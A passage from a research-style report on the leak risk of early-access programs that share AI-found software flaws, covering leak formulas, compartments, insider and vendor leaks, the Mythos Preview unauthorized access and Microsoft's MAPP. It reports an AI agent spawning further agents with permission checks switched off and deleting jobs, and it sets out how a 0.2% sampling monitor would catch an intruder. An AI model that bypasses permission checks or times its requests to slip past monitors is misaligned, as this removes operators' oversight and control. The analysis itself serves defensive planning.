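A holder may also disclose a finding because they believe that doing so will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this becomes more likely as more people can disclose it. In their model, any of N people can act alone, and each wants to act only if the true value of acting, V*, is positive for society. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate of it, which equals V* plus a random error independent of everyone else's.

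If V* is negative, a person mistakes the action for a good one when the error is larger than −V*. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. One such mistake is enough for the action to happen, so

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the basic leak formula, except that p now depends on how harmful disclosure would be and how well people can judge that harm. The table below uses normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so a V* of −2 means the harm is twice the size of a typical error.

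| People who could disclose | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 68% | 7% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99% | 24% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that at V* = −1 the chance passes 50% with four people. It is 49.9%, and the fifth takes it past.)

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The most optimistic person decides whether the group's information is disclosed, and the highest of 200 estimates is likely to be further from the truth than the highest of five, even though the average estimate gets more accurate as the group grows. If the errors are not independent, for example because everyone read the same misleading report, the curse is weaker, but many people may disclose at once.

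The value of disclosure also changes over time. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its embargo from 90 days to 30 if the severity is high or critical, and to 45 otherwise. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that rediscovery is becoming more common, because a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Going from 90 days to 30 cuts recipient-years by two-thirds. But breaking secrecy is less clearly wrong when secrecy is less useful. If V* rises from −3 to −2, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients discloses rises from 7% to 68%. Well-meant leaks could therefore become more common but less harmful individually.

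Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. They describe several ways to do it.

One option is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which should make the errors smaller. If sharing halves the errors, a V* of −1 becomes as easy to judge as −2 was before, and the chance that at least one of five people makes the mistake falls from 58% to 11%. But people may have to reveal the secret to discuss it.

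People can also correct their judgment without talking to each other. Someone whose estimate decides the matter is probably the most optimistic in the group, so they should require a higher estimate before acting. If the true value of disclosure, V*, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, the higher threshold lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure when V* = −1 from 50% to 9%, while a beneficial disclosure when V* = +1 still happens 94% of the time. But the right threshold depends on how many others could act, which Glasswing recipients can't easily find out.

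Finally, people can keep their own opinion and leave the decision to, for example, an existing institution or a majority vote. Letting one person decide would remove the curse, even if that person were chosen for being the tallest. With five people and V* = −1, the tallest person discloses wrongly 16% of the time and a majority 3%. A coordinator who sets an embargo date also decides for the whole group, and presumably knows something about vulnerabilities.

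Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War, is a historical objection to this argument, since a vote among everyone with the same clearance would probably have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in defending unilateral action. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse does not affect collective action by every kind of agent. The threshold calculation supports this, because in it people who allow for their own optimism avoid much of the harm.

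The case for acting alone seems weaker for an unpatched flaw than for the Pentagon Papers, because publication helps attackers immediately and the embargo will end anyway. The case is stronger if attackers are already using the flaw, but a good embargo policy sets a shorter deadline for that situation. Anthropic's allows only seven days.

### What compartments change

A developer can limit the damage from all these leaks by giving each recipient only part of the material. Suppose it divides 200 recipients into ten compartments of 20, each with its own findings. With a p of 0.1%, the risk of a leak somewhere is still 18%, because any of the 200 organizations could leak. But only 20 of them hold any given finding, so the risk to that finding is 1 − 0.999^20, or 2%, and the expected share of findings lost falls from 18% to 2%. With k equal compartments, N becomes N/k in the formula for a single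 finding.

A shared weak point, such as using the same file-transfer service for every list, removes much of this benefit. If there is also a 5% chance of a leak that reaches all ten compartments, the expected share lost is 7%, mostly because of that shared risk.

Compartments can also limit onward sharing. If each holder has ten contacts who don't yet know and a 5% chance of telling each one, r is 0.5. With only four such contacts, r is 0.2, and 200 recipients become 250 holders instead of 400.

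A developer can also give recipients access at different times. CERT/CC notes that the vendors who write a patch usually need early notice, while those who only pass it on or install it can wait. If 10 vendors hold a finding for 60 days and 190 others join for the last 10 days, the total is 2,500 recipient-days, compared with 12,000 if all 200 start together. At a leak rate of 0.02 per recipient per year, the risk of a leak falls from 48% to 13%. CERT/CC considers a leak practically certain once who knows what becomes complex enough, and thinks the coordinator might as well go public at that point.

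Compartments have a cost, because defenders who can't talk to each other can't warn each other. Researchers who study covert groups have modeled this trade-off. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the network that best balances secrecy and communication. In their simplest case, every member is equally likely to be the first one caught, and each of that member's links gives away the person at the other end with probability q. For n members,

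secrecy = the average over all members of (n − 1 − q × number of contacts)/n

information = n(n − 1)/(the sum of the distances between all ordered pairs)

The best network is the one with the highest product of the two, which is either an all-to-all network or a star, in which everyone talks only to one central member. With ten members and a q of 10%, the all-to-all network scores 0.81 and the star 0.49. With a q of 90%, the scores are 0.09 and 0.41. The networks tie at a q of 50%. An early-access program in which recipients report only to the developer is a star, and its weak point is the center. Lindelauf and colleagues find that rings and wheels do better when well-connected members are more likely to be caught.

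Groups with unequal members need a different arrangement. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) studies groups whose members cooperate better if they entrust each other with incriminating information. In one example, two of four members each have a 25% chance of arrest. If the other two each have a chance below 7/16, or about 44%, the group does best as two separate pairs. Above that, the two riskier members should confide in one of the safer members and hold nobody's secrets. A developer could similarly restrict any combined list of findings to its most secure recipients.

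Both models stop after one step, but one exposed member can lead to another and then to a third. *Optimizing Topological Cascade Resilience Based on the Structure of Terrorist Networks* (Gutfraind, 2010) models exposure that spreads from link to link. Small star-shaped cells with a few connections between them did best, because each central member blocks the spread while keeping distances short. Networks held up well until the chance of spreading along a link passed a threshold, after which a single capture could expose a large part of the group. This resembles what happens when r reaches 1. In some of Gutfraind's simulations, the best network became densely connected again at high spreading probabilities, because secrecy was no longer worth the sacrifices it required. CERT/CC's advice to go public follows the same logic.

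It is uncertain how far real covert groups behave like this. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) notes that researchers can't survey covert networks and that little research exists on the resulting biases. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes an analysis of the groups behind attacks in Madrid and Southeast Asia. These groups became more densely connected as the attacks approached and seem to have done little to reorganize for secrecy. People preparing a patch may likewise talk more as the deadline nears, when the most recipients know about the flaw.

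Compartments work for findings, but they do much less for hosted access, because a stolen account isn't confined to its owner's compartment.

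## Staff, contractors and security practice inside each recipient

A recipient's leak rate, λ, combines very different events. Hackers may break into its network, an employee may sell a finding, or a contractor may lose a key. If these happen independently, their rates add up:

λ = B + m × I + S

B is the yearly rate at which outsiders break into the recipient's own network and reach the early-access material. The number of people with access is m, and I is the yearly rate at which each of them leaks something, on purpose or by accident. S is the yearly rate of leaks through contractors, software vendors and cloud services. If B is 0.01, m is 100, I is 0.00002 and S is 0.005, then λ is 0.017, and nearly 60% of it comes from network breaches.

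Most precautions act on only one part. A shorter access list lowers m, background checks should lower I, and better network security lowers B.

### When a short access list helps

Suppose a company with 20,000 employees can open its list of findings to all of them or to only 20. The table sets I to about 4.1 leaks per million people per year, the value Grimes derived from the PRISM program. The values of B are invented, and S is zero.

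| Leak rate from network breaches (B) | Total rate, 20,000 people | Total rate, 20 people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.002 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 0.102 | 0.020 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.282 | 0.200 | 29% |

Cutting the list to 20 people prevents about 0.082 leaks a year in every row, which is nearly all of the leaks in the first row. In the last row, hackers still get the findings about once every five years, whoever is on the list. Cutting the list again, from 20 people to 10, would lower the total leak rate by no more than 2% in any row.

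People and network breaches contribute equally to the leak rate when m = B/I. If B is 0.02, m is about 4,900 people with the PRISM value of I, but only 82 with Grimes's value from the FBI laboratory, which is 60 times higher. Anthropic's upper two tiers cap users per recipient at 75 and 25. Choosing the lower cap reduces the leak rate by about 1% at the PRISM value and by a third at the FBI value.

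The table assumes that an intruder can reach the findings without compromising any of the 20 people. This is often true, because administrators can open the company's bug tracker, backups hold copies, and people email findings to colleagues. If the company keeps the findings on a separate system that only those 20 can enter, an intruder has to compromise one of them, so the restriction lowers B as well as m. Removing the other 19,980 people from a shared server's permissions lowers m but not B.

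AI agents make it harder to count who has access, since they act with the permissions of whoever runs them. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident inside Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, and staff found out only because of the deletion. If an agent had instead copied a list of findings to the wrong place, staff might not have noticed.

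### How often outsiders break in

*Information Risk Insights Study 20/20* (2020), by the security research firm Cyentia Institute, estimated that roughly one in four Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, has a cyber loss event in a given year. The 250 largest were about five times as likely to have one as the 250 smallest. The estimate covers publicly known events of many kinds, including data theft and ransomware, so it leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed or reported.

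A yearly probability of 25% corresponds to a rate of 0.29 incidents a year. B must be much lower than that, because most incidents have nothing to do with early-access material. Ransomware on a hospital's booking system, for example, needn't expose a list of unpatched flaws. The important unknown is the share of incidents that would expose early-access material. If it is 0.7%, B is 0.002, the lower of the two leak rates in the illustrative pool. If it is 7%, B is 0.02, the higher one. For 200 such companies over half a year, the risk of a leak is 18% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

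Either share is believable. Findings are usually a tiny part of what a company stores, which supports the lower share. However, an intruder who knows that a company is in the early-access group may search for them, and a list of flaws in the company's own systems is useful to any intruder who wants to keep their access.

### Leaks through suppliers

In its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company Verizon analyzed 12,195 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data definitely reached someone unauthorized. Third parties were involved in 30%, twice the share of a year earlier. Verizon's definition of third-party involvement includes both a supplier losing a customer's data and attackers using a flaw in software that the victim bought, so 30% is not the share of breaches that contractors cause.

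Suppose nevertheless that 30% of leaks from early-access recipients come through suppliers. A leak rate of 0.02 per recipient-year would fall only to 0.006 even if every recipient made its own network and staff completely secure. In the illustrative pool with 76.9 recipient-years, the risk of at least one leak would drop from 79% to 37%.

Suppliers probably matter more for findings than for most company data, since Glasswing partners needed outside help to sort through their findings. If several recipients hire the same firm, S also includes the common-cause risk that doesn't shrink when the pool does.

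### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-documented case of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview involved one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. A handful of people in a private online forum had access from that day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later.

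The group got in partly through the permissions of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group also used information from an earlier data breach at another AI company. The members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had used the model regularly but reportedly did not use it for hacking because they wanted to avoid detection. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

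Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August, summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gives a fuller account of what is very likely the same incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program use a model, and had then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights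 or reached customer data.

The two accounts match on the month, the kind of supplier and the two weeks, but Bloomberg's source described one contractor and a forum, while Anthropic described several contractors and a technical flaw. Both could be true if one of those contractors shared the access.

Anthropic's 90-minute response was fast, but the two weeks before it mattered more. The users could have collected findings and exploits throughout that time, though they apparently chose not to. An outsider raised the alarm, not Anthropic's monitoring. Monitoring for misuse may have had nothing to detect, since people who avoid suspicious tasks look like ordinary users.

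A route that had existed for several weeks, with Mythos Preview in reach for only the last two, must have been open before the model arrived. The basic model can't represent this, because it puts the risk at nearly zero on the first day and lets it grow from there. If h is the chance that someone already has a way in when the window opens, then

cumulative leak risk = 1 − (1 − h) × exp(−λNT)

If h is 5%, the risk of a leak is at least 5% even with a single recipient and a one-day window. Only closing the route before launch would lower that minimum.

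### How far the size of the pool was to blame

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security firm Contrast Security, who said the leak was "bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access, and that every added company had made the leak more likely.

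The general point is sound, but this incident is poor evidence for it. The contractors worked for Anthropic's suppliers, so they would have had the same route even if Glasswing had had no members. The number of users also didn't make a leak inevitable so quickly. If 5,000 people had access for the two weeks before Bloomberg's report, that is about 190 person-years. Even with Grimes's FBI value, the chance that one of them would leak is under 5%, and with his PRISM value it is below 0.1%.

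A developer should therefore count itself among the organizations that could leak. Its suppliers may employ far more people than are on all the recipients' access lists combined. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people, ten times the 5,000 supposed above, had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. These workers rate and write conversations for training, and most would have had no access to Mythos Preview. The vendors vetted them, not Anthropic, and Anthropic now concedes that a malicious applicant could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

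The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) argues that the failure lay in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls. Recipients have similar gaps. A bank may meet every entry requirement and then send its findings to a small testing firm that has never seen the requirements.

### Reports of access from China

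More serious claims emerged in June 2026. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House imposed its export controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it got in and how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the controls.

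Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gives a second version of the suspicion, in which the suspected group had used the method Amazon found for getting around the safeguards on Fable 5. If so, this would not have required a leak from any early-access recipient, because Fable 5 was on public sale. Both versions rest on unnamed sources and lack evidence that outsiders can check.

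The forum's success doesn't show that anyone else gained access to the model. Lindner had already concluded in April that China must have it, reasoning that a state could surely do what a random forum had done. A state certainly has the skill, but the forum's members also had a colleague on the inside.

Claims that resellers in China were offering access to Mythos have even weaker support. Resale of ordinary Claude access is well established. Anthropic blocks users in China, and ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) describes an economy of "transfer stations", services that pass Chinese customers' requests on to Claude. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

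But buyers can't be sure which model they are getting. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that German researchers audited 17 such services and found that many secretly substituted other models. One service's supposed Gemini 2.5 scored only 37% on a medical test. A seller offering "Mythos" could therefore be delivering Fable 5 or something much cheaper, so an advertisement isn't evidence of a leak unless someone has tested what the seller delivers.

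Resellers split one subscription among dozens of users and buy accounts that thieves opened with stolen credit cards. When Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie, the resellers recruited people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, according to Tom's Hardware. The passport check for individuals in Anthropic's Defense Access tier could fail in the same way, because it proves that a real person applied but not that the same person will use the account.

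### How often people leak

Spying is the best-recorded kind of insider leak. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 known offenders, about three a year. If four million people held US security clearances at any one time, roughly the level of the 2010s, that is about 0.8 cases per million holders per year. The figure is rough because the number of clearances has varied a lot and some of the offenders had no clearance.

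The true leak rate must be higher, because Herbig's count leaves out spies who were never caught, as well as most leaks to journalists and ordinary mistakes. It also covers people the government had vetted and could imprison for talking.

Another rough estimate comes from Anthropic's vendors, which had one known incident among 50,000 people in 11 months, or about 22 per million people per year. Many of the 50,000 probably worked for only part of that time, which would make the true rate higher. Because the estimate is based on a single incident, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 120 per million.

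The table applies each value to 5,000 people with access for six months, and adds the two from Grimes.

| Basis for the estimate | Leaks per million people per year | Risk of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Known US espionage | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Grimes, PRISM | 4.1 | 1% |
| Anthropic's feedback vendors | 22 | 5% |
| Grimes, FBI laboratory | 245 | 46% |

The first three suggest that staff on access lists add little to a pool's leak risk if its total leak rate is near 0.02 per recipient. But these three may not apply to people who handle exploits, because exploits can be sold, whereas the man who exposed the FBI's laboratory had no ready buyer for his information.

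### Vault 7 and Trenchant

In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a developer in the CIA unit that built the agency's hacking tools, copied an archive of them and sent it to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017 as Vault 7. Schulte is serving a 40-year sentence, partly for other crimes.

The CIA had screened its staff about as thoroughly as any employer does, but security inside the unit was poor. In 2017 an internal task force examined the theft and found that users shared administrator passwords, that nothing effective stopped them from copying data to removable drives, and that the unit had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments. Senator Ron Wyden released part of the task force's report in 2020. Shared passwords make m larger than the number of people on the access list, and without compartments one person could take nearly everything.

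The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The system kept such poor records that the agency could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force added that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the material to a hostile state instead. Similarly, a developer whose recipients report no leaks can't be sure that none occurred.

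The second case involves a more senior insider. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the US defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US and allied governments. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and his employer lost $35 million.

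Williams would have been on even the shortest access list. He had full access to the company's secure network, which required multi-factor authentication, and he took the material out on a portable drive. When the company learned in 2024 that one of its tools had leaked, it put him in charge of the investigation. Background checks and strong logins do little to stop an insider who already has full access. A rule requiring two people to approve every export might have stopped him, and so might an outside investigator.

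These cases don't give a leak rate, because the number of people who handle such tools is secret. But they suggest that the risk varies widely from person to person, even though I is a constant in the formula. Most people on an access list may never be tempted, while one with debts, a grievance and a buyer may leak repeatedly for years.

### What developers require of recipients

Anthropic's entry rules cap the number of users, which limits m in the leak rate, and require background checks, which should lower I. They also require multi-factor authentication, which mainly lowers B by making a stolen password less useful.

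OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Verifying identity keeps out some malicious applicants and makes it possible to hold the rest responsible, but it doesn't test whether an honest applicant's laptop is secure.

Neither approach does much to address the risk from recipients' suppliers. A developer can require recipients to impose the same rules on their contractors, but the developer then relies on each recipient's judgment of companies the developer has never dealt with.

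Applicants mostly vouch for their own security, and Anthropic's record is a reason to distrust such assurances, even from an organization that takes security seriously. For eleven months, the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged. During that time, Anthropic could have attested in good faith that it had such filters. When it later searched the stored conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said that discovering the failure made other, similar problems more likely. It had not considered the platforms as a risk in its February assessment.

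Reviewing logs can reveal misuse that entry checks miss. Anthropic reports attacks in which someone used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. Monitoring a small sample works less well. According to rud.is, Anthropic uses a monitor that examines 0.2% of some of its internal traffic. If the sampling is random, an intruder who sends n requests has at least one examined with probability 1 − 0.998^n, which is the leak formula applied to detection. This probability reaches 50% after about 350 requests, and the monitor must still flag the examined request as suspicious.

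### Whether the controls lower breach rates

The evidence is strongest for multi-factor authentication on individual accounts. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023) compared Microsoft business accounts with and without it. It lowered the risk of compromise by about 99%, and by nearly as much when the password had already leaked. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, did not assign the protection at random, and users who turn it on may be more careful in other ways. But the effect is so large that this extra care probably explains only a small part of it.

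The effect on whole organizations is much smaller. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) matched clients' answers about their security with their later insurance claims. Organizations that used multi-factor authentication widely were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. The largest difference, a factor of 5.6, was for hardening, which means removing unneeded functions and insecure settings from computers.

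The two results are compatible. An extra login step protects accounts, but an attacker can also exploit a flaw in a server, trick an employee into running a program, or steal an API key, which usually needs no second factor. An organization is also only as secure as its weakest account, so protecting most accounts leaves much of the risk in place.

If Marsh McLennan's ratios were causal and all leaks came from network breaches, multi-factor authentication would lower the risk of a leak from 79% to 67% in the illustrative pool with a leak rate of 0.02. Hardening every recipient's computers would lower it to 24%, while halving the pool would lower it only to 54%. The real effect of hardening is probably smaller, because organizations that harden their computers tend to do other things well too, and because hardening wouldn't stop an insider like Williams.

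Marsh McLennan's data came from questionnaires, so self-reported answers evidently carry some information. But insurance clients may lose their coverage if they lie, whereas a company that exaggerates its security to a developer risks losing access, and only if the developer finds out.

Ordinary controls won't stop every attacker. Anthropic protects its own model weights with hardware security keys, two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and other controls designed to stop cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods outside the scope of these controls, and says no frontier AI developer currently meets the standard needed to stop them. Few recipients could meet it either, so a state that badly wants the findings may be able to get them from any recipient.

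### Why large companies can have better controls and more incidents

Cyentia's finding that the largest companies have the most incidents is compatible with the evidence that controls work, even though those companies spend the most on security. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of the research, explains that security spending and compromises both rise with exposure, meaning how much there is to attack, and with threat, meaning how hard attackers try. Simple comparisons therefore often show that organizations that spend more on security suffer more compromises. Studies that account for exposure and threat generally find that better security lowers the rate of compromise.

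A large bank has more computers, employees, subsidiaries and suppliers than a small software company, and more money to steal. It also has staff who notice break-ins, and laws in many countries oblige it to report them. Some of the difference in known break-ins between large and small companies therefore comes from how many are noticed and reported.

A recipient's breach count can therefore be a bad guide to its leak rate. Suppose a bank has 0.6 breaches a year but keeps its findings on a separate system, so only 1% of breaches reach them. Its B is 0.006. A small company has 0.05 breaches a year but keeps everything on one network, so 20% of breaches reach the findings. Its B is 0.01. A developer that selected recipients by breach history would choose the small company, although it is more likely to leak.

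The difference in incident risk between large and small companies may also be narrowing. In its *2025 Information Risk Insights Study*, Cyentia found that the yearly probability of an incident had more than doubled over about 15 years for companies with revenue below $100 million, and had fallen by about a third for those above $100 billion. A program that expands from technology giants to local utilities and hospitals is moving toward the group whose risk has risen.

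Early access itself increases the threat to a company, because holding a list of unpatched flaws makes it more attractive to attackers. Its past breach rate therefore understates its future one. The effect is presumably strongest for Glasswing's launch partners, because Anthropic published their names.

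## Countries, disclosure laws and government access

A recipient with a secure network and loyal staff is still subject to its country's laws and officials. The law may require it to report software flaws to the state, including flaws it has promised to keep secret. Without such a law, officials may still get the material by using general powers to order cooperation or by pressuring a company that needs their contracts and licenses. A confidentiality agreement may also offer less protection in some countries than in others, because the developer has to discover a breach, prove it, and find a court willing to punish it.

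Any finding that reaches a government the developer didn't approve has leaked. The leak does little harm if officials use the finding to protect their own networks, but a lot of harm if they pass it to hackers.

### Counting governments

The risk depends on which countries the recipients are in as well as how many there are, because recipients in the same country share a government. If a country has n recipients and each has a chance a of passing a finding to the government during the window, the government learns of it with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n, by the basic leak formula.

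If a law requires reporting and companies obey it, each company's chance of passing on the information, a, is close to 1, so a single recipient is enough for the government to get it. If officials instead apply informal pressure and each company has an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of 19 companies does so is 62%. Removing 18 of them would lower that chance to 5%, but it would not reduce the risk from a reporting law that the remaining company obeys.

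Now let g be the chance that a government both learns of a finding and lets it reach attackers. For a pool spread over K countries, with λ covering every other kind of leak,

risk that the finding reaches an attacker = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − g_K) × exp(−λNT)

If g is 1% everywhere, 20 recipients in one country add a 1% risk through their government, while 20 recipients in 20 countries add 18%. In practice, governments differ so much that one could account for nearly all of this risk.

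### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

In 2008, before AI models could find software flaws, Microsoft set up an international early-notice program called the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft releases most security patches on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of each month. Customers take time to install them, so makers of antivirus software and similar products try to block attacks in the meantime. MAPP gives those companies advance notice so they can start sooner. The Wire China, a business news outlet, reports that MAPP had around 100 partners in 2025. Microsoft tells most of them about coming patches 24 hours ahead, and a smaller vetted group up to two weeks ahead. Partners sign a confidentiality agreement, and their contracts forbid them from taking part in attacks.

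At least 19 of the partners, about one in six, were Chinese, although China accounts for less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue. They included large technology companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Another Chinese partner, NSFOCUS, was founded by members of the Green Army, China's first patriotic hacking group.

In 2012, Microsoft publicly blamed one partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for a leak of details about a serious Windows flaw. Microsoft had investigated and found that the company broke its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* announced the company's removal and tighter controls, starting with that year's May patches. An expelled partner stops receiving notices, but specialists who spoke to The Wire China doubted that Microsoft could do much more without help from the US government.

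The 2012 case is also weak evidence that Chinese partners leak more than others. If one partner in six was Chinese then too, there was a one-in-six chance that a single culprit would be Chinese even if all partners were equally likely to leak.

In 2021 Microsoft reportedly suspected two more Chinese partners, whose names did not become public. A Chinese group called Hafnium and other state-linked hackers had broken into tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Microsoft considered sharing less with partners in certain countries, according to Windows Central (2025), but evidently left the program much as it was. (Huawei and Qihoo 360 had lost their places in 2019 and 2020 for a different reason, US export controls.)

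### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. In 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in it the day before Microsoft released a patch. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), the last of three MAPP notices about those flaws went out on the day the attacks began.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrates an attack on SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and wins $100,000 |
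| 24 June | First notice to MAPP partners |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice, and the earliest attacks Microsoft has found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | Attacks that lead to the first public reports |
| 21 July | Microsoft releases fuller fixes |

Attackers took over more than 400 servers, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Their victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China. It regards two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as state hackers. The third, Storm-2603, installed ransomware. China denied involvement.

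Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked. It has not published a finding that one did, and nobody has produced a name, a message or a stolen document. The argument for a leak rests on the timing and on how the exploit worked. Dustin Childs, of the security firm Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere" in an interview that SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* summarizes. He pointed out that the first notice goes out two weeks before a patch and that the attacks started within those two weeks. The exploit also got around a patch that Microsoft hadn't yet released.

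The third notice and the first attacks both came on 7 July, but the shared date is probably unimportant. Anyone who first learned of the flaws that day would have had only hours to write an exploit and choose targets, so if the leak came from MAPP, it more likely followed an earlier notice.

How strongly the timing points to a leak depends on when attackers would have started without one. The contest was about 54 days before the patch, and MAPP partners knew of the flaws for the last 14. If attackers working independently were equally likely to start on any of the 54 days, they would have started in the last 14 about 26% of the time. Attackers using a MAPP leak would always have started in those 14 days. The timing therefore multiplies the odds of a leak by about four, which raises an initial estimate of 20% to about 50%. But writing an exploit takes time, so late starts were more likely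 even without a leak. If independent attackers needed at least four weeks after the contest, the 20% estimate should rise only to about 32%.

Patch Tuesday also follows a public calendar, so an attacker who already had a working exploit would have had a good reason to use it before 8 July, even without Microsoft's notices.

The second part of Childs's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a patch that closes only one path to a flaw can miss an exploit whose author has never seen the patch. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), which carries a Reuters timeline, reports that the July patch didn't fully fix the flaw. SecurityWeek also found Microsoft's account confusing on exactly which flaws the attackers exploited and when. If the attacks of 7 July relied on a variant that the notices didn't describe, a leaked notice would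 do less to explain them.

People other than MAPP partners also knew: the researcher, Microsoft's engineers and the contest's organizer, which is Childs's employer. Everyone else could see from the contest result that SharePoint was worth examining, which makes rediscovery more plausible than usual. The attacks of 18 July are even easier to explain without a leak, because by then anyone could have compared the patched software with the old version to find what had changed.

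The timing of the attacks does suggest a common source. Specialists told The Wire China that several groups rarely start using the same unpatched flaw at once. Three independent discoveries on nearly the same day would be a remarkable coincidence, though one group could have found the flaw and shared it with the others. A MAPP leak is a serious possibility and may be the most likely single explanation, but it is unproven.

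A company may restrict access because it can't rule out a leak, so Microsoft's later restrictions alone don't show that one occurred. However, *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats them as apparent confirmation that China's government passes MAPP material to hackers. Windows Central also infers from them that Microsoft found leakers.

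Counting the two suspected leaks as well as the confirmed one triples any leak rate calculated from MAPP. About 100 partners over 17 years make 1,700 recipient-years, so the rate is 0.0006 a year with the confirmed leak alone and 0.0018 with all three, which is close to the lower rate in the illustrative pool. However, a partner with 24 hours' notice holds unpatched findings for only about 12 days a year. If every partner had 24 hours' notice, the 1,700 years would shrink to 56 years of holding a secret, and the rates would rise to 0.018 and 0.054. Some partners get two weeks' notice, so the true rates are lower than these. Glasswing members can hold unpatched findings all year, so the rate per year of holding a secret is more relevant to them.

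### China's 48-hour rule

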